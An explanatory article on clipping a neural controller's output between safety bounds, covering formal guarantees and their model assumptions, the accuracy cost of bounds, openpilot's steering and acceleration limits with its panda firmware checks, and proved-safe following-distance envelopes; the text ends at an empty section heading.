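# Clipping a learned controller's output between safety bounds: what the bounds guarantee and what they cost in accuracy

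## How a clipping safety layer works and what it can promise

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements, such as a speed or a water level, into commands, such as an acceleration or a valve setting. Engineers have traditionally written controllers as explicit rules or equations. A learned controller is a model, usually a neural network, whose parameters are fitted during training to examples or to a reward. It can do well where nobody has a good explicit rule, and it can replace a trusted controller that is too slow to run in real time. But a network may have millions of parameters, and good behaviour on the examples is weak evidence of how it will behave in situations unlike any of them.

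One response is to leave the network as it is and to put a small, checkable piece of software between it and the machine. Researchers call such software a safety filter, which *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes as an automatic mechanism that monitors a system's state and modifies the intended action when it detects a risk. A clipping layer is about the simplest filter there is. Write x for the situation, meaning everything the machine has measured, and y for the raw output, the value that the network returns before the layer acts. The layer holds a lower bound L(x) and an upper bound U(x), either of which may change with the situation, and it computes

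clip(y) = min(max(y, L(x)), U(x)).

The inner step raises y to L(x) if y is below L(x), and the outer step lowers the result to U(x) if it is above U(x). With bounds of 1 and 4, a raw output of 0.3 becomes 1, a raw output of 5.2 becomes 4, and 2.7 stays 2.7. The difference U(x) − L(x) is the bound width.

Clipping can be built into the network itself. *Learning a Stable, Safe, Distributed Feedback Controller for a Heterogeneous Platoon* (2024) writes it as clip(y) = U − ReLU(U − L − ReLU(y − L)), where ReLU is a standard network component that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. Three extra layers with fixed weights can therefore keep any network's output between constant limits L and U. For a single number, clipping returns the closest allowed value, which makes it the one-dimensional case of projection onto several constraints at once. Clipping corrects one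 number and leaves the network in control, unlike switching designs such as the Simplex architecture, which transfer control entirely to a verified backup controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues extend that architecture to neural controllers in *Neural Simplex Architecture*.

The bounds can change with the situation, as in a water tank example from *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016). A controller chooses the flow into a tank, with negative values for draining, and the level x must never rise above a maximum m. The pipes can supply or drain at most 1 litre per second, and the controller runs again after at most ε seconds. Mitsch and Platzer allow any flow between −1 and (m − x)/ε. Suppose the tank holds 10 litres and ε is 2 seconds. At a level of 6 litres, the upper bound is 2 litres per second, which restricts nothing because the pipes cannot deliver that much. At 9 litres, the upper bound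 is 0.5. If a network returns 0.8, a clipping layer lowers the flow to 0.5, and two seconds later the tank is exactly full. When the controller runs again, the upper bound is 0, so the level cannot rise further. The same reasoning applies at every later step, whatever the network returns, so a level that starts between empty and full stays in that range.

### What has to be true for the output to be safe

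The argument holds only if the program computes the formula correctly, L(x) never exceeds U(x), every value between the bounds is safe, and the real tank behaves like the one in the model used to derive the bounds. An engineer may call any of these conditions "verified", but the word means something different for each.

Verifying the program means proving that the code correctly computes the formula. This is the easy part because a clip takes only two comparisons, but the code can still mishandle some inputs. A network whose arithmetic has gone wrong, for instance by dividing zero by zero, can return the floating-point value NaN ("not a number"). Every less-than or greater-than comparison with NaN is false, so a clip that consists of two if-tests will pass NaN on to the machine.

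Proving a program correct down to its machine instructions takes a lot of work, as *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) shows. VeriPhy starts from a safety proof about a model, generates a wrapper around an untrusted controller and compiles the wrapper to machine code, with a proof at each stage that the safety result still holds. The original proof is about real numbers, but a processor computes with numbers of fixed length, so the compiled wrapper uses small intervals that contain the true value. Bohrer and colleagues list what must still be trusted, which includes the cores of two theorem provers (about 12,000 lines of code), a hand-written parser, the arithmetic solvers, and the assumption that the untrusted controller cannot interfere with the wrapper's memory. That last assumption matters for a clipping layer of any size, because if a faulty network program can overwrite U(x),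 the proof about the clip no longer guarantees a safe output.

A separate proof must show that L(x) ≤ U(x), because the program reports no error when this condition fails. If L(x) is 3 and U(x) is 2, the inner step returns at least 3 and the outer step cuts this to 2, so the layer returns 2 for every raw output, which is below the lower bound. This can happen in the water tank. At 13 litres, the upper bound is −1.5, but the pipe can drain only 1 litre per second, so no flow satisfies both limits. Between 0 and 10 litres, the upper bound is never negative and the lower bound is −1, so the condition holds. The layer keeps the level in that range if it starts there, so the proof must assume a starting level between 0 and 10 litres.

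In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) state this condition explicitly for a wide class of methods. The system has to start in a state with at least one verified-safe action, and the check accepts an action only if every state it can lead to also has one. If the system reaches a state without a verified-safe action, the layer needs some other instruction. According to the review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), advanced vehicle architectures typically make small corrections while they can and switch to a different driving mode in critical cases where the safety constraints leave the ordinary calculation without a solution.

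The guarantee also requires every value between the bounds to be safe. An output is safe if it keeps the system within its safety requirement both now and in the future. An acceleration that causes no collision in the next tenth of a second may still make one unavoidable. Checking only the two bounds is not enough. A car approaching an obstacle in the middle of the road may be able to steer safely to the left or right of it, but not at an angle halfway between. The bounds therefore have to fit inside one unbroken range of safe outputs, which may mean excluding another safe range entirely. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, assume a safe set without such gaps. They consider the assumption mild because practitioners commonly construct a simpler set that lies inside the true one.

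"Verified" here refers to a mathematical statement about a model of the system. The usual method, as Krasowski and colleagues describe it, is to compute a set that contains at least every state the system could reach after an action, and to accept the action only if the whole set is safe. This check may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one. The verified outputs are therefore a subset of the safe outputs, sometimes a much smaller one, and this matters a good deal for accuracy.

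### The model of the world

A proof about the model cannot show that the model matches the real system, and every model of a physical system deviates from it somewhere. If the real system fits the model, Mitsch and Platzer write, the proven properties hold. "Otherwise, all bets are off." In the tank example, if the level is 9 litres and the controller next runs after 3 seconds instead of 2, the layer still allows 0.5 litres per second and the level reaches 10.5 litres. If the sensor reads 9.0 litres when the true level is 9.4, the layer allows the same flow and the level reaches 10.4 litres after 2 seconds. In both cases the tank overflows although the code is correct, the bounds are in order and the proof contains no mistake. This is why Bohrer and colleagues treat assumptions about the environment as no less safety-critical than the control logic.

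One of the two standard ways to reduce the risk is to put slack into the model. Krasowski and colleagues require a "conformant" model, meaning one that covers every safety-relevant behaviour of the real system, including behaviour that stems from noise or ignorance. For the tank, this could mean allowing for delays of up to 3 seconds and sensor errors of up to half a litre. At a reading of 9 litres, the upper bound is then (10 − 9.5)/3, or about 0.17 litres per second instead of 0.5. At that reading, the slack removes two thirds of the inflow that the network could previously choose, even when the sensor is perfect.

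The other option is to check the model while the system runs. ModelPlex generates monitors that compare each observed step with what the model allows and start a fail-safe action when a step falls outside those limits. This helps, but safety still depends on the model, because a monitor can detect a deviation only after it has begun. Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee safety only if the real system's deviation from the model is bounded.

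*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) includes the same dependence in a general definition. It defines a safety guarantee as requiring a world model, a specification (a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The specification can also be wrong, even when everything else is right. The tank's specification rules out only an overflow. If a pump downstream burns out when the tank runs dry, the layer will still let the network drain the tank, and the guarantee will still hold.

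The tank argument covers every raw output and every level from empty to full. Many systems do not allow such a proof, and Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an upper limit on the probability of a violation as a guarantee. A probabilistic requirement sets the largest acceptable probability of failure under a stated distribution of situations. If engineers check it with a statistical test, the test's confidence is the probability, over the random draw of test samples, that a system that breaks the requirement will not pass. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without intervention and so "probably" fails less than once in a million miles. This evidence is rather weak. If failures are independent, a car that fails once per million miles on average will complete such a run about 37% of the time, so the confidence is only about 63%. The conclusion also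 holds only for the kind of driving in the test, and it may no longer hold if, say, human drivers get used to autonomous cars and drive more aggressively around them. A proof for all inputs needs no distribution of situations and avoids the risk of an unlucky sample, but it depends just as much on the world model.

### What clipping does to accuracy

A layer that always returned the same harmless value would be safe but useless, so we also need to measure how clipping affects accuracy. We do this by comparing the output with the target function, which is the function the network should reproduce, such as a trusted but slow controller. The approximation error is the distance between an output and t, the target function's value in the same situation.

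If t lies between the bounds, clipping never increases the error. The proof takes three cases:

- If L(x) ≤ y ≤ U(x), the layer leaves y alone and the error stays the same.
- If y > U(x), then t ≤ U(x) < y. The error was y − t and is now U(x) − t, which is smaller.
- If y < L(x), the same argument applies with the directions reversed.

When the bounds contain the target t, clipping the controller's output y cannot increase its error, so |clip(y) − t| ≤ |y − t|. If the bounds contain the target in every situation, clipping cannot increase the average error or the largest error.

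Tepakbong, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *Super-fast rates of convergence for Neural Networks Classifiers*, prove a version of this for fixed bounds −D and D. They needed networks with bounded outputs for a theorem about classification and wanted to be sure that the bounds did not make the networks worse at approximation. Their shorter proof uses the fact that clipping never moves two numbers further apart. Clipping also leaves a target within the bounds unchanged, so the clipped output cannot be further from the target than the raw output was. The argument treats each situation separately, so it also holds when the bounds vary from one situation to another, and it holds however the network was trained.

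If the target t lies above U(x), the error is at least t − U(x), because the layer never outputs more than U(x). If t lies below L(x), the error is at least L(x) − t. More data, training or parameters cannot reduce the error below this distance from the target to the nearer bound. Clipping can also increase the error. If the network outputs t exactly, for example, clipping raises the error from zero to that distance.

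Suppose the target value is 2.0 and the network returns 3.5, an error of 1.5. The table shows the effect of three pairs of bounds on this output, and the smallest and largest errors that any network could have when its output is clipped to the same bounds.

| Bounds | Width | Clipped output | Error | Smallest possible error | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 4] | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
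| [1, 2.5] | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| [1, 1.8] | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The network outputs 3.5 when the target is 2.0, an error of 1.5. The bounds [1, 4] leave this output unchanged, while [1, 2.5] reduce the error to 0.5. The bounds [1, 1.8] exclude the target but give the smallest error, 0.2, because the network overshoots by much more than the upper bound falls short. A network that returned 2.0 would have no error under the first two pairs of bounds, but [1, 1.8] would still leave an error of 0.2, the minimum for any model under those bounds.

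Measuring accuracy only after clipping can hide how badly a network has failed. With bounds of [1, 2.5], raw outputs of 2.6 and 350 both become 2.5, an effect Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. It is therefore useful to record the raw output as well, to distinguish a slight error from a complete failure.

### Bounds for safety and bounds for accuracy

Bounds can serve either safety or accuracy. A permitted range is meant for safety, so it must lie inside the set of safe outputs and is defined without reference to the target. An enclosure is meant for accuracy and must contain the target's value, but it may also contain unsafe values.

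Widening a permitted range gives the network more freedom and makes the target less likely to fall outside, but it may also admit unsafe values. Widening an enclosure makes it more certain that the target is inside, but weakens the limit on the error. With an enclosure, the clipped output and the target both lie between L(x) and U(x), so they differ by at most U(x) − L(x). This holds for any network, including one with random parameters.

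An engineer should therefore make a permitted range narrower when unsure of it, but make an uncertain enclosure wider. Likewise, the engineer has to round the upper bound of a permitted range down, because a value just above the true limit may be unsafe, and round the upper bound of an enclosure up.

A permitted range may exclude the target for either of two reasons. The target may be unsafe in that situation, for example because the trusted controller has a flaw, in which case the error floor is necessary for safety. Or the target may be safe but the check was too coarse to confirm it, in which case a sharper analysis could remove the floor without any loss of safety. We can't tell from the error alone which of the two has happened.

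One pair of bounds can serve both purposes only if the range between them contains the target and includes only safe outputs, so the target must itself be safe. Bounds that enclose a trusted controller's output do not automatically meet this condition, because a value close to a safe command may still be unsafe.

An enclosure also gives a baseline for judging the network. A layer that ignored the network and always returned the midpoint of the bounds would never be off by more than half their width. In the example, the midpoint of [1, 2.5] is 1.75, which misses the target by 0.25. The clipped output misses it by 0.5, so at least in that situation, the designers would do better without the network.

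## Fixed limits on steering and acceleration in openpilot

The simplest bounds are two constants that don't change with traffic. openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from the company comma.ai, relies on such limits on public roads. It keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed, and it runs on a small device that owners add to their cars. On its home page, *make driving chill*, comma.ai reports more than 30,000 cars with one of its devices and more than 350 supported models.

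A neural network does the steering. comma.ai trains it inside a second, larger network that generates driving video (*openpilot 0.11*, 2026). According to *openpilot 0.10* (2025), the default mode still used a hand-written policy for following the car ahead, while in "Experimental" mode the network also chose the acceleration. The limits apply to the command itself, whether a network or a rule produced it.

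### The limits and the standards behind them

comma.ai sets out two requirements in its official documentation, *Safety*. The driver must be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its trajectory too quickly for the driver to react safely. The limits serve the requirement about trajectory. comma.ai takes them from two international standards, ISO 11270 for lane keeping and ISO 15622 for adaptive cruise control, and says that the steering limits amount to 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation for a sideways deviation of 1 metre.

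A car with constant sideways acceleration a moves ½at² sideways in t seconds, so moving 1 metre in 0.9 seconds requires about 2.5 m/s², a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. A car 1.9 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.7 metres wide, has 0.9 metres on each side. The worst steering command within the limits would therefore take it to the line in a little under 0.9 seconds.

For acceleration, *Safety* cites the standard but gives no figures. In 2024, comma.ai's software for Toyotas limited acceleration to 2.0 m/s² and braking to −3.5 m/s², the same values the company published in 2018. These limits set L = −3.5 and U = 2.0 in every situation, so the bound width is 5.5 m/s².

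Some of openpilot's steering limits are not strictly constant. On cars that accept a steering angle instead of a torque, the maximum angle can change with speed. In 2018, comma.ai also required that a driver be able to overpower the steering with less than 3 newton-metres of extra torque, and some of its code lowers the torque limit when the driver turns the wheel the other way. But none of these limits depends on other vehicles, unlike bounds that vary with the gap to the car ahead.

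### From the network's output to the car

A command passes through four stages:

1. The driving software chooses a steering command and an acceleration. In comma.ai's 2024 code, the planner (*Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longitudinal_planner*) imports a clip function and the constants ACCEL_MIN and ACCEL_MAX. The speed controller (*Source code for selfdrive.controls.lib.longcontrol*) also works within a pair of acceleration limits.
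2. A program written for the particular make of car applies its own limits and packs the command into a message for the CAN bus, the network that connects the car's internal computers. For Toyotas, the 2024 program stopped at 1.5 m/s² instead of 2.0, "for tuning reasons".
3. The message goes to the panda, a microcontroller that sits between openpilot's main computer and the car. The panda's safety firmware checks the message before it can go any further.
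4. The car's own steering and brake computers carry out the command. openpilot uses the messages that manufacturers designed for their own assistance systems, so the manufacturer's built-in protections still apply, as comma.ai points out in *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*.

The safety argument depends on the panda. In 2018, comma.ai classified everything on the main computer, including the code that chooses the car's path, as affecting quality but not safety. A bug there may make the car drive badly, but the panda is supposed to keep the car's behavior within what a driver can correct.

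The panda starts up in a mode in which it sends nothing. Once the software has selected a mode for the car, the variable controls_allowed determines whether control messages may pass. Turning on cruise control sets it, and cancelling cruise control or pressing the brake clears it. Under comma.ai's 2018 requirements, the panda must block every nonzero gas, brake or steering command while it is cleared. The bounds L and U are therefore both zero until the driver engages the system again.

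### Blocking a command instead of clipping it

The driving software clips out-of-bounds commands, but the panda blocks them. In *opendbc*, the description of the repository that holds the safety code, comma.ai explains that the firmware "allows or blocks" control messages depending on its state. *openpilot 0.11* describes the safety checks as "threshold comparisons". A comparison can accept or reject a command but cannot correct it. The panda therefore passes a command y only if clip(y) = y, and otherwise the car receives no new command.

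Blocking an out-of-range command can cause a much larger error than clipping it. comma.ai's 2024 software for General Motors cars limited steering torque to 300 units, equal to 3 newton-metres. Suppose a bend requires 295 units and the network returns 310. Clipping would reduce the command to 300, an error of 5. If the panda blocks the message and the car's steering computer responds by dropping the torque to zero, the error is 295. The proof that clipping never increases the error for a target within the bounds does not apply to blocking. After a missing message, the steering computer may briefly hold the last command or switch the assistance off, depending on the manufacturer.

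Blocking is therefore safe only if the driver can also cope with a sudden loss of steering. In 2018, comma.ai made this a separate requirement. If the torque disappears mid-turn, the driver must have at least one second before the car significantly leaves its path.

In return, blocking allows the trusted code to be simpler. To clip a command, the panda would have to write a new message, including the checksum the car uses to detect corrupted data, and different makes calculate the checksum differently. Blocking also makes a fault easier to notice, whereas clipping on the panda could hide it by turning repeated absurd commands into plausible ones.

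Clipping in the software and blocking in the panda work best together. If the software clips at or inside the panda's limits, ordinary overshoots by the network never lead to a blocked message. The Toyota software left a margin of 0.5 m/s². Had it clipped at 2.2 m/s², the panda would have interrupted normal driving whenever the network's output called for brisk acceleration. If a bug disables the software's clip, the panda still blocks messages that exceed its limits.

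### Limits on the rate of change

Constant limits alone would allow a command to jump from one extreme to the other. A car in a left-hand bend may already be accelerating left at the limit of 2.5 m/s². If the command flips to full right, the car accelerates away from its intended path at 5 m/s² and is 1 metre off after 0.63 seconds, instead of the 0.9 seconds it would take if the car had been driving straight.

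comma.ai therefore also limits how much the steering command can change from one message to the next. Let u be the last command sent, r the largest permitted rise and d the largest permitted fall. The permitted range for the next command is the overlap of the fixed range and an interval around u:

lower bound = max(L, u − d), upper bound = min(U, u + r).

In the General Motors software, torque could grow by up to 10 units or shrink by up to 15 per command, at about 33 commands per second. After a command of 295, these rate limits allow a next command between 280 and 305, and the fixed limit of 300 narrows that range to 280–300. Torque takes at least 30 commands (0.9 seconds) to rise from zero to full and at least 20 commands (0.6 seconds) to fall back to zero.

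The lower bound can't exceed the upper bound here, because the last command lies within both the fixed range and the range the rate limit allows. It can exceed it if the fixed range is replaced by one that varies with speed. Suppose the steering angle may change by at most 2 degrees per command, the last angle was 10 degrees, and the maximum angle for the car's speed has just dropped from 10 degrees to 7. The rate limit requires an angle of at least 8 degrees, but the maximum is now 7, so no command satisfies both. Engineers who let the range vary with speed have to show that it never tightens faster than the rate limit lets the command change.

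A rate limit can also delay an urgent command. *Safety* states no rate limit for braking, so this example uses 2.5 m/s³, which *hyundai longitudinal tuning*, the documentation of a modified openpilot called batpilot, attributes to ISO 15622 for speeds above 20 m/s. A car is travelling at a steady 30 m/s (108 km/h) when its network detects a stationary lorry and returns −3.5 m/s², the strongest braking allowed. If the software sends 50 commands per second, each can differ from the last by at most 0.05 m/s², so the car reaches full braking only after 70 commands, or 1.4 seconds.

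By then the car has travelled 41 metres and slowed by only 2.4 m/s. It needs another 108 metres to stop, for a total of 149. Without the rate limit, it would have stopped in 129 metres. If the lorry is 129 metres away, the rate limit makes the car hit it at about 12 m/s (43 km/h) instead of stopping just short, even though the network returned the right command at the right moment.

### What the limits guarantee

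The limits are meant to give an attentive driver time to correct a bad command. They do not guarantee that the car avoids a collision, and sometimes they rule out every command that would. At 30 m/s, with a stationary vehicle 100 metres ahead in its lane, the car must brake at 4.5 m/s² or more to stop in time. Every permitted acceleration, from −3.5 to 2.0 m/s², leads to a crash unless the car steers around the obstacle or the driver steps in. The limits therefore keep all outputs safe only if "safe" means that the driver can take over, not that the car stays clear of obstacles.

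A driver who brakes at 8 m/s², which a good car can manage on a dry road, stops from 30 m/s in 56 metres. If the obstacle is 100 metres away, the driver has about 1.5 seconds to notice that openpilot is not responding, and at 60 metres just over a tenth of a second. This time depends on the traffic, and limits on the commands cannot lengthen it, because a car that keeps its speed and lane is within every limit. In *Safety*, comma.ai acknowledges that an alert driver is "necessary, but not sufficient", and openpilot also monitors the driver for signs of distraction.

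Several recent crashes fit this description. On 21 September 2026, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation into five crashes in which cars equipped with openpilot hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). NHTSA has confirmed that the system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", and its early review suggests that openpilot may have failed to detect the vehicles or respond to them adequately. Comma.ai reported that the device in one fatal crash appeared to have been running third-party software.

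None of this shows that the panda let an excessive command through. A system that fails to detect a stopped vehicle can cause such a crash even if its limits work. But the investigation is at an early stage, and TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe* quotes the regulator as saying that it still has to "verify system status for each incident".

### Wider limits and less time to react

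comma.ai could let openpilot take sharper bends and brake harder by widening the limits, but a faulty command would then do more before the driver could intervene. The table shows this for steering at 30 m/s. It treats the limit as a constant sideways acceleration a. The tightest bend the car can follow then has a radius of v²/a, where v is the speed, and a faulty command moves the car 1 metre off a straight path in √(2/a) seconds.

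| Sideways acceleration limit | Tightest bend at 30 m/s | Time to a 1 m deviation | Deviation after 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 m/s² | 720 m radius | 1.26 s | 1.4 m |
| 2.5 m/s² | 360 m radius | 0.89 s | 2.8 m |
| 5 m/s² | 180 m radius | 0.63 s | 5.6 m |

Doubling the limit halves the radius of the tightest bend but shortens the time the driver has to react by only about 30%. The last column shows how far off course the car is if the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react. Under a limit close to openpilot's, it is already 2.8 metres off, most of the way into the next lane, and under the doubled limit it is twice as far off. The 0.9 seconds that comma.ai quotes is enough only for a driver who is watching the road and ready to steer.

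The risk from braking falls mainly on the traffic behind. Raising the limit from 3.5 to 8 m/s² would cut the stopping distance at 30 m/s from 129 metres to 56. But if the network brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and the driver takes a second to override it, the car will have slowed by 8 m/s instead of 3.5, with another car perhaps 20 metres behind. Because the limit is constant, comma.ai cannot allow emergency braking for real obstacles without also allowing it for imaginary ones.

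### How comma.ai tests the safety code

comma.ai assures the panda's code by analysis and testing, not by mathematical proof. The company lists its methods in *opendbc*. Automatic tools search the code for common programming errors and for violations of MISRA C:2012, a set of rules for writing safer programs in the language C. Unit tests, which run small parts of the program on chosen inputs, check the safety logic for each supported car variant, and comma.ai requires them to execute every line. Before each release, it also tests openpilot in simulation, on the actual hardware and in vehicles.

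Tests can execute every line of a safety check without revealing that a limit is missing. For example, if a programmer wrote a check that blocks accelerations above 2.0 but forgot the limit on braking, tests with 1.9 and 2.1 would execute every line and pass, yet the check would allow a command of −9.

comma.ai also uses mutation testing to examine the tests themselves. A tool deliberately introduces small errors into the code, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", and reruns the tests. If they all still pass, they have a gap. *openpilot 0.11* reports that a new tool cut this procedure from 45 minutes to 30 seconds, which makes it practical to run after every change. But mutation testing can only alter code that exists, so it would not reveal the forgotten braking limit.

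comma.ai also stopped testing the full range of values and now concentrates on values around each limit, because a threshold comparison can change its answer only there. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the code contains just the comparisons the tester has in mind. Rate limits make the assumption harder to check, since the answer also depends on the previous command. If both commands are 16-bit numbers, there are about 4.3 billion pairs, which a computer could still try one by one. Once the driver's torque, the speed and the timing also matter, trying everything soon becomes impossible, and only a proof could cover all cases. Code this small would be a good candidate for the kind of proof that Bohrer and colleagues built for VeriPhy.

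Anything comma.ai establishes about its firmware applies only to cars that run that firmware. openpilot is open source, and owners can compile a version of the firmware that lets every message through. comma.ai's rules for modified versions forbid weakening the checks on excessive actuation and require anyone who changes the safety code to keep the full test suite and pass it. The company bans violators and their users from its servers, but a car can carry out steering commands without those servers.

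## Acceleration bounds proved safe for a car that follows another

openpilot's constant limits permit the same acceleration whether the car ahead is 200 metres away or 5. To rule out rear-end collisions, the upper bound has to fall as the gap closes. An engineer can derive such a bound from the equations of motion. A theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, can then confirm that the bound keeps the cars apart for as long as they drive.

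### The largest safe acceleration

A follower drives at speed v behind a leader at speed w, with a gap d between them. The follower's controller sets an acceleration a, which stays fixed until the controller runs again, at most T seconds later. The follower can always brake at b or harder, and the leader never brakes harder than B.

In the worst case, the leader immediately brakes at B until it stops, while the follower holds its acceleration for the whole interval and then brakes at b. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, bases its safe following distance on much the same scenario.

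A car that brakes at b from speed s stops after s²/(2b) metres. The follower covers vT + aT²/2 during the interval, reaches the speed v + aT, and then needs (v + aT)²/(2b) to stop. The leader stops after w²/(2B). The follower therefore stops behind the leader if

vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) ≤ d + w²/(2B).

The left side increases with a, so the safe accelerations form a single interval from −b up to the largest a that satisfies the condition. That largest a can serve as the upper bound U. The lower bound L is −b, the hardest braking the follower can count on.

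Take v = 20 m/s, w = 15 m/s, b = B = 6 m/s² and T = 0.5 s. The condition becomes 43.33 + 1.79a + 0.021a² ≤ d + 18.75, and solving it for a gives

U = √(669 + 48d) − 43.

At a gap of 30 metres, U is about 2.92 m/s². A follower that accelerates at that rate for half a second travels 10.36 metres and needs another 38.38 metres to stop, for a total of 48.74 metres. The leader stops 48.75 metres ahead of the follower's starting point, so the cars end up almost touching. In practice, an engineer would subtract a margin from d.

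The table clips a raw output of 2.5 m/s² at several gaps, with the upper bounds rounded down.

| Gap | Upper bound (m/s²) | Bound width (m/s²) | Clipped output (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 2.92 | 8.92 | 2.50 |
| 28 m | 1.86 | 7.86 | 1.86 |
| 25 m | 0.23 | 6.23 | 0.23 |
| 20 m | −2.64 | 3.36 | −2.64 |

At a gap of 14.6 metres, the upper bound reaches −6 m/s², and full braking is the only output allowed. The narrower range also limits accuracy. If the network is meant to imitate a controller that would accelerate at 1.0 m/s² at a gap of 25 metres, the approximation error there is at least 0.77 m/s².

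### When the condition suffices

The condition compares only the points where the two cars stop, so it may not rule out a collision before then. It does rule one out if b ≤ B, meaning that the braking the follower can count on is no stronger than the leader's hardest braking. Suppose the bumpers are about to touch, so d = 0, and the follower can still stop behind the leader's stopping point. Then v²/(2b) ≤ w²/(2B). Since b ≤ B, the follower's speed v is at most the leader's speed w, so the follower isn't closing in.

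The argument fails if the follower can brake harder than the leader. For example, if both cars start braking at the same moment, the follower at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s and the leader at 4 m/s² from 15 m/s, the follower needs 25 metres to stop and the leader 28. Even a gap of 1 metre therefore satisfies the condition. But the follower gains 3.1 metres on the leader before their speeds match, so with that gap the cars collide while both are moving. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the rules, goes through the possible patterns of relative speed to show where the gap is smallest.

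The formula also holds only if the follower does not stop before the interval ends. A car at 1 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² stops in a quarter of a second, after 12.5 centimetres. With T = 0.5 s and b = 6 m/s², the formula gives only 8.3 centimetres, because it includes reverse motion after the car has stopped. When v + aT < 0, a correct implementation therefore needs to use the stopping distance v²/(2|a|) instead.

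The proof also assumes that the cars drive in one straight lane, the leader doesn't reverse, and the follower's brakes reach full force at once. Real brakes take time to build up, and *Vision Zero* (2019) gives a version of the safe distance in which deceleration grows at a limited rate. If deceleration rises steadily to 6 m/s² over half a second, a car at 20 m/s needs 38.3 metres to stop instead of 33.3. The extra 5 metres restrict the network about as much as shortening the gap by 5 metres would.

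### How uncertainty narrows the range

Suppose the sensor reports a gap of 30 metres but is only accurate to within 2 metres. The layer has to assume a gap of 28 metres, which lowers the upper bound from about 2.9 to about 1.9 m/s². If it assumed 30 metres when the true gap was 28, it would let the raw output of 2.5 m/s² through. In the worst case, the follower would then be 1.2 metres short of the distance it needed to stop and would hit the stationary leader at 3.8 m/s (14 km/h).

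Other quantities in the formula are uncertain too. The table shows the upper bound at a measured gap of 30 metres under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Upper bound (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| All values exact | 2.92 |
| Gap may be 2 m shorter than measured | 1.86 |
| Same, and leader may be 0.5 m/s slower than measured | 1.20 |
| Gap and speeds exact, but follower can count on only 5 m/s² of braking | −0.60 |

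In this example, uncertainty about the brakes restricts the follower far more than uncertainty about the sensor. A follower that can rely on braking at only 5 m/s² instead of 6 has to slow down at a distance where it could otherwise have accelerated briskly. A wet road could easily make a difference of this size, so an engineer who fixes b for the worst road makes the bounds much tighter than necessary on a dry one. The layer could loosen them somewhat by estimating the road's grip while driving, but the safety argument would then depend on that estimate.

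### A proof for unlimited time

The calculation covers a single decision. To extend it to every decision on a trip, we can track the points where the two cars would stop if the follower braked at b and the leader at B. The leader's stopping point never moves backwards, because it stays where it is if the leader brakes at B and moves forward if the leader does anything gentler. The condition ensures that the follower's stopping point at the end of the interval is not beyond where the leader's stopping point was at the start. So when the controller runs again, the follower can still stop in time by braking at b, and the upper bound is at least −b. The same reasoning applies to every later interval.

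Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for such proofs about programs that interact with physical motion. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce it with a car that chooses its own velocity. A model in this logic can set a variable to any number at all, test a condition and discard the runs that fail it, let quantities change according to a differential equation, and repeat all this any number of times. For the follower, the claim to prove has the form

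safe start → [(control; motion)\*] no collision.

"Control" sets the acceleration a to any value of at least −b that passes the test, and "motion" moves both cars for at most T seconds. The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The claim therefore covers every acceleration the test allows, in every order, on a trip of any length.

Proving that a loop never leads to a collision requires an invariant, a statement that is true at the start, remains true after each pass, and rules out a collision. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is safe. Its invariant is essentially the one above: the follower is behind the leader, and the follower's stopping point is behind the leader's. The proof assumes that the follower's guaranteed braking is weaker than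 the leader's maximum. It uses symbols instead of particular numbers, so it holds for all speeds and brake strengths that meet its assumptions.

The set of all actions such a proof allows is called a control envelope. The proof covers every controller that stays within the envelope, so a network can safely output any action in it. For the follower, the envelope in each situation is the range of accelerations from −b to U.

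Two safe envelopes can differ greatly in width. In the one Strauss and Mitsch verify, the follower may choose any acceleration its engine and brakes allow if the gap would be safe even under the car's maximum acceleration. Otherwise, it must brake at b or harder. With a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s² and the other values as before, the safe gap is 30.15 metres. At 30 metres, this envelope requires braking at 6 m/s², while the bound derived above allows acceleration of up to 2.92 m/s². If a network returned the correct value of 2.5 m/s², clipping it to the narrower envelope would introduce an error of 8.5 m/s², while the wider one would leave it unchanged.

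Finding a wide envelope by hand takes skill, and researchers have begun to automate it. *CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that takes a sketch of the controller with the conditions left blank and fills in conditions that are as permissive as possible. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) treats the task as a game between controller and environment, in which an envelope is a winning strategy that leaves some choices open.

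### Networks that may already stay inside the envelope

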